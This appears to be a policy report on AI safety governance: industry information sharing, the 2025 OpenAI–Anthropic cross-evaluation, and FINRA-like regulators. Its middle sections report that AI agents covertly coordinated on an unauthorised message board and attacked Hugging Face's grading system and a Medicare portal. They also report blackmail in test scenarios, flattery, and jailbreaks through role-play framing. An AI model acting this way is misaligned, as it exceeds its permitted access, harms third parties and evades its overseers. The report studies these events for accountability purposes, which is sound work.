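The companies also apply such rules to one another. In August 2025, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools for allegedly using Claude in building new GPT models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. The dispute appears to have been about competition rather than any risk that OpenAI would release a version of Claude without safeguards.

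The online journal Just Security makes a third argument, that copied abilities could reach the Chinese military. This would justify action by the US government even if no American company lost money. But the argument concerns national security, and a body whose only goal is AI safety would have to decide whether national security is part of its mandate.

Sharing information about distillation therefore serves both safety and commercial interests, and the commercial interest is probably why three fierce competitors agreed to it so readily. Critics see similar mixed motives in the wider campaign against open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, thinks safety rules for such models could entrench the largest companies.

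The work can still be useful despite the mixed motive. Monitoring that catches someone copying a model can also catch someone planning a cyberattack, and Toner recommends measures that help against both. She worries that a company that concentrates on distillation may neglect hackers and dishonest employees, even though it isn't clear how much Chinese developers gain from distillation. Similarly, the Forum's members may concentrate on the threat that costs them sales and neglect others.

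### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. They published the results on 27 August.

Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six models were already on sale, and each company used the other's through the public interface that any software developer can pay for. Each also relaxed some of the outside filters that would have blocked the tests.

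*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Anthropic mainly used a version of Claude to play a user and draw the tested model into unusual situations. Another copy of Claude then scored the conversations, usually with no information about which model was being tested. The misuse scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns.

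OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which reason at length before answering, matched or outperformed Anthropic's own models overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with clearly harmful requests, including requests for advice on planning terrorist attacks, and often did so when simply asked directly. Every model except o3 tended to flatter users somewhat, and in extreme cases models encouraged what looked like delusions. In separate fictional scenarios where models could blackmail somebody, o3 did so in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%.

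OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were good at following their developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke false answers, the Claude models refused up to 70% of the time, which avoided many errors but made them less useful. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made up more answers.

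Each company reported areas where the other's models beat its own. The tests also found weaknesses common to both companies' models, which are the easiest kind for rivals to discuss. When Bowman and colleagues let an automated tester choose its own approach, it got harmful answers from all six models, usually by presenting the request as education, role-play or fiction.

The comparison was rough, and both companies warned readers against precise rankings. Anthropic had built its tools for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors using them in about 6% of conversations. OpenAI kept its models' reasoning secret for commercial reasons, so Anthropic's researchers couldn't run any test that needed it, while OpenAI's report includes passages of Claude's reasoning.

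The timing was a more serious limitation. As Lawfare points out, the exercise focused on models the companies had already released, so no finding could delay a launch. OpenAI had also released GPT-5 by the time the reports appeared. An outside researcher with funding could have run many of the same tests, though not those that required relaxed filters. The main novelty was that each company agreed to let a competitor publish unflattering results about it.

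Bowman and colleagues expected joint exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and need people who know the other company's models. They thought publishing the tests for anyone to use would spread the benefits more widely. OpenAI wanted more standard testing tools and thought the British and American institutes could help provide them. Anthropic's promise of September 2026 similarly offered employee-like access to outside evaluators rather than to a competitor. Evaluators who actually had such access could examine a model before release, when a bad result can still lead to changes.

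### Two breaches and who heard about them

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026. Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found four days later, on 20 July, that its own agents had probably carried it out.

OpenAI published its report on 26 August, and the outside investigators METR and Redwood Research published theirs the same day. METR's *Brief independent investigation* found that the supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation was scored and were less interested in stealing the answers.

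Other developers can use that kind of detail to check whether their own isolated agents have found a way to communicate, and whether a test gives agents a reason to attack the system that grades it. OpenAI revealed a good deal that most companies would prefer to keep private. But it had little chance of keeping the incident quiet once Hugging Face had announced the attack, so its openness is weaker evidence of what it would do if nobody else knew.

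OpenAI didn't tell the Australian government about the breach of the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, until weeks after learning of it. During those weeks, unless the government had found the breach itself, it couldn't fix the security flaw, check what had happened to patients' data or warn anybody.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| First known disclosure | Hugging Face, to the public, three days after the attack ended | OpenAI, to the Australian government |
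| OpenAI's delay | Just over five weeks from identifying its agents to the detailed reports | Weeks from learning of the breach to telling the government |
| Outside investigation | Reports by METR and Redwood Research | None among the disclosures described here |

Five weeks is a reasonable time for a thorough investigation when the victim already knows about the attack, but it is a very long time for a victim to wait for a first warning.

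The Forum's agreement wasn't designed to help either victim, Hugging Face or the Australian government. Neither is a member, so neither could receive information through it. OpenAI may have warned the other five companies early, but the agreement's confidentiality would keep outsiders from knowing. Such a warning would protect only those companies' models.

The Forum argues in its May brief that deadlines for reporting incidents should leave time for proper analysis, because hurried reports are unreliable. That is a good reason to delay explaining an incident's cause, but not to delay reporting that it happened. The EU's 2022 cybersecurity directive, NIS2, sets separate deadlines for these steps. Companies it covers must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report about a month later. Australia's planned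 rules for frontier developers would also require rapid reporting, but the government hasn't specified a deadline.

A deadline that runs from discovery still depends on the company being honest about when it discovered the problem. It helps if another organisation has also recorded the incident, because the developer then can't easily hide it. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes other cases that became public that August. In British safety tests, models took 19 actions to try to hack third parties. In another case, OpenAI and the testing company Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for a test of OpenAI's models with internet access. Outside testers can cause incidents as well as find them.

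### A centre that shares and a body that judges

American banks, electricity companies and companies in other industries have long exchanged warnings about cyberattacks through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). A member that spots an attack tells the centre, which passes the warning to the rest, often without saying who sent it. The centre doesn't grade its members. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed such a centre for AI security, led by the Department of Homeland Security.

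For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and research what would do most for AI security. The experts ranked dedicated, trusted systems for sharing threats, incidents and lessons second for importance, behind a national policy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI, and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Three members of the research team work for Irregular, which sells security tests to AI companies and could profit from some of the recommendations. The paper's disclosure statement lists several of these, including auditing and new standards, but not information-sharing.

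Meserole would prefer to strengthen existing channels, because building on established trust is faster than starting again. He runs one of those channels, so he has an interest in the answer, but his point about trust is reasonable. However, a centre whose members included hospitals, cloud providers and government agencies could have passed a warning to organisations like the two victims of 2026. The Forum would have to expand its membership far beyond frontier developers to do the same.

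Neither a centre nor the Forum in its present form punishes anybody. Another kind of body could collect the same information and also judge the companies that supply it. Its members would then have a reason to say less, although combining the two roles looks efficient because whoever enforces safety rules needs to know what has gone wrong.

Suppose a developer has a near miss that no outsider has noticed. Writing it up costs $50,000 in staff time, and the advice that comes back is worth $100,000. If the institution that receives the report only shares information, the developer gains $50,000 by reporting. If the institution also judges its members, there might be a 10% chance that the report leads to an investigation costing $2 million. That adds an expected cost of $200,000, so the developer keeps quiet because it would expect to lose $150,000 by reporting.

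The judging body can change this in two ways:

- It can look for concealed near misses. If it finds 30% of them, a penalty above $500,000 for concealment makes honesty the cheaper choice.
- It can go easy on companies that report themselves. If an investigation after a voluntary report costs only $400,000, the expected cost falls to $40,000 and the developer gains $10,000 by telling.

The Forum makes the same argument without the numbers. It writes in its brief that organisations "will rationally limit what they share" if sharing information can trigger a duty to report it to a regulator. The companies that fund the Forum would benefit from weak reporting duties, so it has an interest in making this argument. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and other industries have taken it seriously.

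In the 1970s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence, decided that pilots would be more candid about their mistakes with another agency. Since 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, has collected their reports and removed the names before passing on the lessons. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish people, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

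An AI centre could copy that division. Developers would send it reports of near misses, new attacks and strange behaviour in tests, while the law would require them to tell a regulator and the victims about serious incidents. In its brief, the Forum supports separate routes like these, but wants the companies that must report to help define which incidents count. Those companies know the technology best, but they would gain from a high threshold. Somebody without a stake should make the final decision, because otherwise a developer could classify a breach as a near miss and report it only through the confidential channel.

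Confidentiality should cover only the report itself, not the events it describes. A regulator that learns of an incident from a victim, a whistleblower or its own inspection must still be free to investigate and demand the company's records. Otherwise, a developer could shield itself from oversight by reporting embarrassing facts to the centre first.

Sharing and judging can both serve the goal of safety, so limiting a body to that goal doesn't prevent a conflict between the two functions. In this respect, a body with a single goal can still be too broad.

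The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations both grades utilities and gets them to share information. Its inspectors visit the plants, so it doesn't rely on what the utilities choose to disclose, and its members can't easily leave. An AI association that had no inspectors, and whose members could easily leave, would be in a much weaker position. If it started grading its members, they would tell it less, and it would have little other information to base the grades on.

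## Industry money and the independence of safety research

Independent researchers can look for problems without waiting for a developer to report them. But they need funding, and two of the best-known funds for AI safety research take money from the developers whose models the researchers study. Research funded this way can still be valuable, and how much harm the money does depends on which decisions the funder can make.

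### Four ways to shape a study

A funder can influence research through four channels:

- **Choice of questions:** what to study, and what to leave alone.
- **Choice of researchers:** who gets the first grant, and who gets another one.
- **Control of data:** who holds the raw results and can analyse them.
- **Control of publication:** who can delay, edit or stop a paper.

Bias in the choice of questions is the hardest to detect, because every study can be honest. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites an analysis of research projects sponsored by food companies, which found that about 40% of the projects looked at lack of exercise as a cause of ill health and only 10% looked at highly processed food. Drug companies can get a similar effect by choosing an easy comparison. In a 2006 overview cited in the same article, most industry-funded trials compared the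 company's drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can show that a drug works without testing whether a rival's drug works better.

Sponsors often control the data too. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* examined trials published in The Lancet, a leading medical journal, along with their protocols, the plans that researchers write beforehand. The sponsors often entered, stored and owned the data, and the academic authors rarely analysed it independently. In another 12 trials that looked independent, some sponsors could stop the trial early or had imposed confidentiality clauses.

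A company that controls publication can mislead readers even if the researchers do everything right. Suppose it pays for 20 careful studies of a safeguard that does nothing, and each study has a 5% chance of finding a benefit by luck. On average, one will. The company can publish only that study, and readers will then see well-run research in the safeguard's favour.

A narrow mandate helps only with the first channel, and only in part. If a fund's sole goal is AI safety, its managers can't easily spend the money on showing how much AI raises productivity. But they can still fund many studies of how criminals misuse chatbots and none of whether developers rush their tests. The food companies' projects would have qualified for a fund devoted to preventing obesity, since lack of exercise does contribute to it. A narrow mandate can also give managers a respectable reason to reject an awkward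 question as out of scope. And it doesn't determine who picks the researchers, who holds the data or who can block a paper's publication.

### The evidence from drug trials

The best measurements of how a sponsor's money affects research come from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. These papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

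The results are risk ratios. A ratio of 1 means the outcome was equally common in both groups, and a ratio above 1 means it was more common in industry-sponsored studies.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treatment appears to work | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| The authors' conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| The results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
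| The conclusions match the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Adequate blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

A ratio of 1.27 means that if 60 out of 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, about 76 out of 100 industry-sponsored studies would too. The four papers on harms were too few to show whether sponsorship makes a difference there.

Sponsored studies were no worse than others on the usual measures of quality, and they were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received the treatment. Lundh and colleagues conclude that the standard checks for bias miss whatever makes sponsored studies more favourable. Easy comparisons and unpublished failures would both make them more favourable. The mismatch between results and conclusions also suggests that some of the bias enters when researchers write up their findings.

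A second source of funding may help keep research independent. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* finds that 92% of trials with only industry money favoured the sponsor, compared with 80% of those that also had other funding. But these were all heavily cited trials, and the two groups may have tested different kinds of treatment.

The Cochrane figures also have limits, because sponsors were not assigned to studies at random. A company may pay mainly for trials of drugs that it has good reason to think will work. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy and low for conclusions.

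The figure of 1.27 doesn't necessarily apply to AI. A drug trial usually tests one product, and its sponsor clearly gains if the product does well. An AI safety study may test six companies' models at once, or develop a method that no company sells. It is also harder to guess which result an AI company wants. A developer might welcome a finding that its model is alarmingly capable, because that impresses investors. It might also welcome a finding that models anyone can download are dangerous, because they compete with its own.

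Good methods don't rule out a sponsor's influence. This probably applies to AI too, since *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent* reports the same pattern in research on tobacco, nutrition and chemicals. One remedy in medicine is a guideline, *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which recommends that researchers state in advance what part the funder will play in a trial's design, conduct, analysis and reporting, and what authority it has over each. An AI safety fund could require the same statement from every grantee at almost no cost.

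### The Council for Tobacco Research

In January 1954, when studies had begun to link smoking to lung cancer, American cigarette companies placed an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers promising to pay for research into tobacco and health. They set up a committee with that single stated purpose and renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964. Over four decades, it gave scientists roughly $300 million.

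Outside scientists on an advisory board chose most of the grants, and the recipients were generally respectable researchers. In a survey that K. Michael Cummings and colleagues published in 1991, more than 90% of the council's grantees who replied agreed that smoking causes serious and often fatal diseases. So the companies didn't need to find scientists who believed that cigarettes were safe.

Tobacco companies relied mainly on choosing which questions to fund. They spent much of the money on basic research into how cancer and heart disease develop, and little on studying the harm that cigarettes do. Even when the studies were honest, the companies could use them to tell the public that research was continuing and that the harm from smoking was still in question.

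The council also used two of the other channels, though on fewer projects. From the 1960s, industry lawyers chose who received funding for "special projects", partly to find scientists who could help the companies in court or before Congress. The council used control of publication in the 1970s, when Freddy Homburger exposed hamsters to cigarette smoke and found growths in their throats. It had changed his grant into a contract that gave it more say over the results. He later said that its representatives had pressed him not to call the growths cancer and had threatened to end his funding. Control of data seems to have mattered least, because ordinary grantees kept their own data.

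The council closed in the late 1990s as part of legal settlements. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the cigarette companies had deceived the public for decades and had used the council to do it.

We know all this because lawsuits forced the companies to release their internal documents. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study*, which covers a different industry project, on second-hand smoke, argues that only these millions of pages let outsiders see how the companies shaped research. Someone who read only the council's published papers would have found mostly sound science. Anyone judging an AI safety fund today has no such documents, so the fund's written rules matter more than the quality of its papers.

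### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute also takes industry money and has a narrow purpose, which is to study how air pollution affects people's health. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and car and engine makers founded it in 1980, and the two sides pay equal shares of its core budget. Each had reason to distrust research that the other had paid for alone. A 1977 law also required manufacturers to show that their emission controls didn't create new health risks, so they needed evidence that the EPA would accept.

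The institute has a board of directors who work for neither sponsor. Its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the prosecutor whom President Nixon had removed during the Watergate scandal. Below the board, the institute divides the work between two committees of scientists:

1. The research committee decides which questions to study, asks for proposals, and selects and supervises the researchers. The sponsors can suggest subjects but don't make the decision.
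2. The researchers carry out the study and write a full report.
3. The review committee, whose members had no part in choosing or supervising the study, examines the report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses.
4. The institute publishes the report with the commentary, whether or not the results suit either sponsor.

The publication rule deals with the problem of the 20 studies, because the 19 that found nothing are published too. The second committee deals with the subtler problem that people who chose a project and oversaw it for three years want it to have been worthwhile, even if they have no financial interest in the result.

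The institute's hardest test came from the Six Cities study. Harvard researchers had followed about 8,000 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 they reported that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one, after allowing for smoking and other differences. The EPA relied on this study and a larger one by the American Cancer Society when it set new limits on fine particles in 1997. Industry groups expected the limits to be very expensive and demanded the raw data, as did their allies in Congress. Harvard refused to make the data public because it had promised the participants confidentiality.

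Harvard and its critics agreed to let the Health Effects Institute settle the matter. The institute chose a new team under Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa and gave it access to the confidential records. The team checked the data and repeated the original calculations, then tested whether other statistical methods or explanations changed the answer. In 2000 it reported an increase of 28%, almost the same as the original figure, which confirmed the case for stricter pollution limits even though vehicle makers had helped to fund the institute.

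An industry can't easily dismiss a finding from a body it half funds and whose rules it accepted before it knew the result. But the reanalysis didn't end the dispute. Members of Congress demanded the raw data again in the 2010s, and in 2018 the EPA proposed to restrict its use of studies whose data weren't public.

The tobacco council and the Health Effects Institute both had narrow mandates and industry money, so neither the mandates nor the money can explain why they turned out so differently. More likely explanations are the institute's rules and its second sponsor, which wanted the opposite of what the first did. Two cases are too few to tell which mattered more. A fund sponsored only by AI developers would have to rely on rules alone.

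### The AI Safety Fund

The two AI funds differ mainly in who runs them:

| | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | October 2023 | July 2025 |
| Size | $10–12 million | Over £27 million |
| Developers and cloud companies that pay | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Other backers | Four philanthropic donors | British, Canadian and Australian public bodies, charities, investors |
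| Grants | $4 million to 12 recipients, then over $5.2 million to 11 | £50,000 to £1 million each for 60 projects |
| Who runs it | The Frontier Model Forum | The UK AI Security Institute |

The AI Safety Fund began with an intermediary between the companies and the researchers. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, a non-profit, the Meridian Institute, would administer the money with advice from independent experts, company experts and experienced grantmakers. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* explains that Meridian said in June 2025 that it was closing, and that the Forum has managed the fund directly since then. The Forum's board consists entirely of its member companies' staff, so the companies whose models the grantees test now control the organisation that hands out the grants.

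Even under Meridian, the fund's rules limited which questions grantees could study. The fund would pay only for research on models already deployed, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This was partly practical, since outsiders seldom get to see models before deployment, but it also meant that no grantee could find a problem in time to delay a launch. The Forum says it will spend the remaining money on "narrowly-scoped research projects" that address urgent obstacles, which leaves its managers a good deal of discretion.

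The fund's selection of researchers has become more open in one respect. The fund invited the recipients in its first round, but chose the second round's 11 from more than 100 proposals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* credits "a rigorous review process" but doesn't name the reviewers or mention the advisory committee. The 11 include several universities and Apollo Research, which is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users. These recipients don't appear to have been chosen for their willingness to please the fund's backers.

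The fund promised at the start that results would be public. One of its grantees, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 test prompts on dangerous bacteria, and the Frontier Model Forum reported that their release was awaiting a review of whether they could help an attacker. That is a good reason for delay. But a reviewer who answers to the developers could also call a result hazardous when it is only embarrassing, so someone who doesn't answer to them should make the final decision.

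The Virology Capabilities Test is some evidence that the funders haven't suppressed unwelcome results. The fund supported the test, and SecureBio reported that OpenAI's o3 model outscored most of the expert virologists who took it. But a company could see that result as a warning about its product or as praise for it, so its publication isn't very strong evidence of the fund's independence.

### The Alignment Project

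The Alignment Project pays for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend and keeping them under human control. A government institute runs it, so its structure is closer to that of the Health Effects Institute. The UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that more than 800 applications arrived from 42 countries and that the institute shortlisted 101. Its staff helped those applicants improve their plans, and then expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals.

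OpenAI gave £5.6 million ($7.5 million), which was about a fifth of the total and well over half the size of the AI Safety Fund. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the gift doesn't influence the selection process and only allows the project to fund more of the proposals it had already vetted. The dates support this, because applications closed in September 2025 and OpenAI announced the gift in February 2026.

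However, companies can also influence the project through the seven expert advisers who guide its direction. One of them, Zico Kolter, sits on OpenAI's board, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted, but the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists him only as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Another, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind. The other five come from universities and a non-profit, so these two can't outvote them. Still, the official list should state that one adviser helps govern a company that pays for the project.

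The project mainly studies how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even when it tries to, and how to design systems that don't try. Every developer would like answers to both questions. Neither question is about whether a particular company's safeguards work, which other staff at the institute test.

The public rules on data and publication are incomplete. The UK government's *The Alignment Project* says that businesses that apply must accept extra terms required by the funders, but it doesn't say what those terms are. If they give a funder rights over results, they matter more than anything in the selection process.

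The project also depends on its backers' willingness to fund it again. The government promised a second round for the summer of 2026, but by August the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said that a similar programme was unlikely that year. Researchers who hope for another grant have a reason not to annoy potential funders, and this can affect what they study even if no donor says anything.

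### An endowment that donors can't take back

Scott Wallsten, who heads the Technology Policy Institute but writes in his own name, proposes an endowed research institution meant to remove that dependence. He wants AI companies and foundations to provide $250 million. The institution would spend about $12 million a year, just under 5% of the endowment. Donors would get no board seats, no veto and no right to reclaim the money. Trustees would serve staggered terms, so that nobody could replace them all at once, and would have to declare conflicts of interest publicly.

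Wallsten's closest precedent for the funding is Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep posts. Meta put $280 million into a trust for the board and can't take the money back. But he also treats the board as a warning, because its remit, which Meta set before giving up control of the money, covers individual posts and not the larger questions about how Meta runs its platforms.

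The same could happen to Wallsten's institution. He acknowledges that founders influence an institution most when they create it, through the trustees they appoint and the mandate they write. Under his timetable, the institution would open with a smaller sum from two or three AI companies and one or two foundations, then use its early research to persuade donors to pay for the endowment. It would therefore choose its first director, scholars and subjects while it still needed the companies' goodwill, which adds to the risk. Raising the whole sum before hiring anyone would be safer, though donors may not want to give $250 million to an institution that hasn't produced anything.

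Wallsten doubts the whole idea, partly because research that leads to heavier regulation could protect the largest companies. He suggests that governments might do better to adapt institutions they already understand, such as aviation regulators, or to rely on several smaller bodies. He also says AI governance may lack a problem definite enough for such an institution to solve, whereas the nuclear strategists of the 1950s knew they wanted to prevent a catastrophic war.

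An endowment protects a bad institution as well as a good one. Wallsten wants people with no stake in an institution's survival to review it, and says its founders should redesign or abandon it if it hasn't influenced a single decision after five years. That is sensible, but somebody would need the power to enforce it, and they could also use that power to threaten an institution that publishes something unwelcome.

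### Can outsiders do the research at all?

Developers can reply that independence is of little use to researchers who lack the models, computers and colleagues they need. OpenAI makes a moderate version of this argument. It says that frontier developers are uniquely placed to do research that depends on their newest models and a lot of computing, which outsiders often find difficult, but that developers have no advantage in many kinds of useful research.

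How strongly the argument applies depends on the type of research. Theoretical work needs neither a frontier model nor a developer's permission. One Alignment Project grant, for instance, went to economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Wallsten's institution would study how companies and governments behave, so it wouldn't need access to models either. He notes that strategists developed the theory of nuclear deterrence without needing uranium.

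Experiments on released models need money but little cooperation from developers, because anybody can pay to use the models. Technical staff are scarce, but the UK institute says it has recruited more than 100, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Computing is harder to get independently of industry, because the largest cloud providers are frontier developers themselves. Amazon Web Services and Anthropic supply some of the Alignment Project's computing. If a fund gives its grantees cash for computing, they can at least choose where to buy it.

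The argument is strongest for research on unreleased models, training methods and the reasoning that companies hide from users. Only the developer has these, so no endowment can buy them. A developer that grants access can set conditions, and so control the data even if it hasn't paid for the study. OpenAI, for example, withheld its models' reasoning from Anthropic's researchers during the two companies' joint tests.

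The Six Cities reanalysis suggests a way around the problem. Krewski's team worked on records that it couldn't release, but Harvard couldn't suppress the findings. A contract with an AI developer could let researchers examine a secret model on the company's premises and publish whatever they found, except for trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. Someone other than the developer would have to decide what to withhold under those exceptions. Harvard accepted its arrangement when Congress was pressing it for the data, and a developer that faces no such pressure can refuse.

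## Industry-funded bodies that set and enforce rules

A developer can ignore even an independent researcher's findings unless someone sets and enforces rules that require it to act on them. Several plans from 2026 would give that job to bodies that developers fund. Whether such a body can be strict with the companies that fund it depends on who sits on its board, how it sets its fees, whether companies have to join, what penalties it can impose, who supervises it and who hears appeals.

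AI developers and American officials mention the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) more often than any other model, and it has had to settle all six of these questions.

### FINRA's rules and powers

FINRA is a private non-profit that regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms and over 600,000 people who work for them. It writes rules, licenses brokers, inspects firms and punishes offenders. It dates from 2007, when the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), a self-regulatory organisation founded in 1939, took over the New York Stock Exchange's regulation of its member firms.

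Under FINRA's by-laws, board members from outside the industry must outnumber those from inside it. Member firms elect seven of the industry's representatives: three from small firms, one from medium-sized firms and three from large firms. The largest firms therefore can't fill every industry seat, although they pay far more than smaller firms.

A firm's fees depend mainly on its revenue, the number of brokers it employs and how much it trades. FINRA publishes the rates, so no firm can negotiate its own. FINRA has to file any change to the rates with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for securities markets, which can suspend the change. FINRA keeps the fines it collects but doesn't count on them in its operating budget, so it has less reason to fine firms to raise money.

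Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA. This protects FINRA's independence as much as its income. If a body with voluntary membership costs $300 million a year to run and its largest member pays a third of that, a quarrel with that member could cost the body $100 million a year, and its staff would know this. A company that must belong to stay in business can't credibly threaten to leave.

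FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, or bar an individual from working for any member firm, which usually ends that person's career in the industry. A firm or broker that disputes a charge first gets a hearing before a FINRA panel. It can then appeal to a council made up mostly of people from outside the industry, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. The SEC also approves FINRA's rules, inspects its work and can remove its officers.

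In November 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought that a private body probably can't use power granted by federal law to put a firm out of business unless the government can review the decision first.

### When NASD also ran a stock market

FINRA's predecessor, NASD, is a useful example of a multi-purpose institution. It regulated brokers, and for 25 years from 1971 it also ran the Nasdaq stock market, where many of the firms it regulated made their money.

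In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. In 1996 an SEC investigation found that NASD had failed to enforce its rules properly against the dealers, who had too much influence over its disciplinary work. NASD put regulation into a separate subsidiary and gave outsiders at least half the seats on its boards. Over the next decade it sold its stake in Nasdaq.

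NASD's history fits the argument for a narrow mandate quite well. NASD wanted a successful market, and that success depended on the dealers it was supposed to discipline. But it changed its structure, board and enforcement budget at the same time, so we can't tell how much separating regulation from the market achieved by itself. FINRA now leaves lobbying to the brokers' trade associations, but people still accuse it of going easy on its members.

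### Criticisms of FINRA

In *A FINRA for AI?*, a Fortune column, Kahn (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerages that fund it over small investors. Whistleblowers have said that it does little about problem brokers at the largest firms. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, thinks its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to follow the rules.

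The size of FINRA's fines gives Bennett some support. In 2021 FINRA fined the share-trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $13 million more, its largest penalty up to then. The fine was substantial, at about 6% of Robinhood's 2020 revenue, but the company's revenue nearly doubled in 2021.

FINRA has stronger penalties than fines, but it can use them more easily against individuals and small firms. Expelling a bank with millions of customers would hurt the customers, so the bank knows that FINRA is very unlikely to do it. An AI body would have the same problem if its only serious penalty were to expel Google. A penalty that applies to a single model would work better, because blocking one release hurts the developer without cutting off users of its other products.

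Another complaint is that FINRA labeled no firms "restricted" in the first year it had the power to give high-risk firms that label. SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 firms that seemed to deserve it, though SLCG advises people who bring securities lawsuits and so has some interest in finding bad brokers. The threat of the label may also have worked, since a firm can avoid it by first getting rid of brokers with poor records. Outsiders can't easily tell from the lack of labels whether the threat worked or FINRA failed to enforce the rule.

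FINRA's defenders can also point out that government supervision doesn't reliably do better. Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, had served on NASD's board, which reflects badly on self-regulation. But the SEC also missed the fraud, despite receiving six substantial complaints about his business over 16 years.

FINRA also publishes brokers' disciplinary records. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru used them in a 2019 study, which found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. The result is embarrassing for FINRA, which lets many of these people keep working. But outsiders could find it only because FINRA had made the records public, and nobody could do a similar study of the warnings that AI developers exchange through the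 Frontier Model Forum.

### Hassabis's proposal

In his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis calls for an American standards body for frontier AI, modeled on FINRA. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, so his own models would be among the first it tested. He expects industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need a lot of computing power and would have to compete with developers for staff.

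In his essay, Hassabis says that the board should include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, but he doesn't say how many. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he described a board with an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. A founder who followed only the essay could give the experts two seats out of ten.

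The body would choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. A model that passed the thresholds would count as frontier-class wherever it came from, and whether or not its developer published the weights. All other models would be exempt. Hassabis then wants two stages:

1. Developers voluntarily share a frontier model for review up to 30 days before its release. The body tests it for cyber, biological and other serious risks and for signs of deception, working with federal agencies and the US national laboratories where national security is involved.
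2. Once the tests have proved "effective and robust", a model has to pass them before its developer may deploy it in the United States.

The 30 days in the essay are a maximum, but Kahn describes the plan as asking for at least 30 days, which would be a considerably stronger commitment. A developer that handed over a model two days before launch would comply with the essay's wording, though hardly with its intent.

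At first the body would write its tests in consultation with the developers. Later it would write them independently and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter. Hassabis also wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. Under American competition law, such coordination would probably need more than informal government support.

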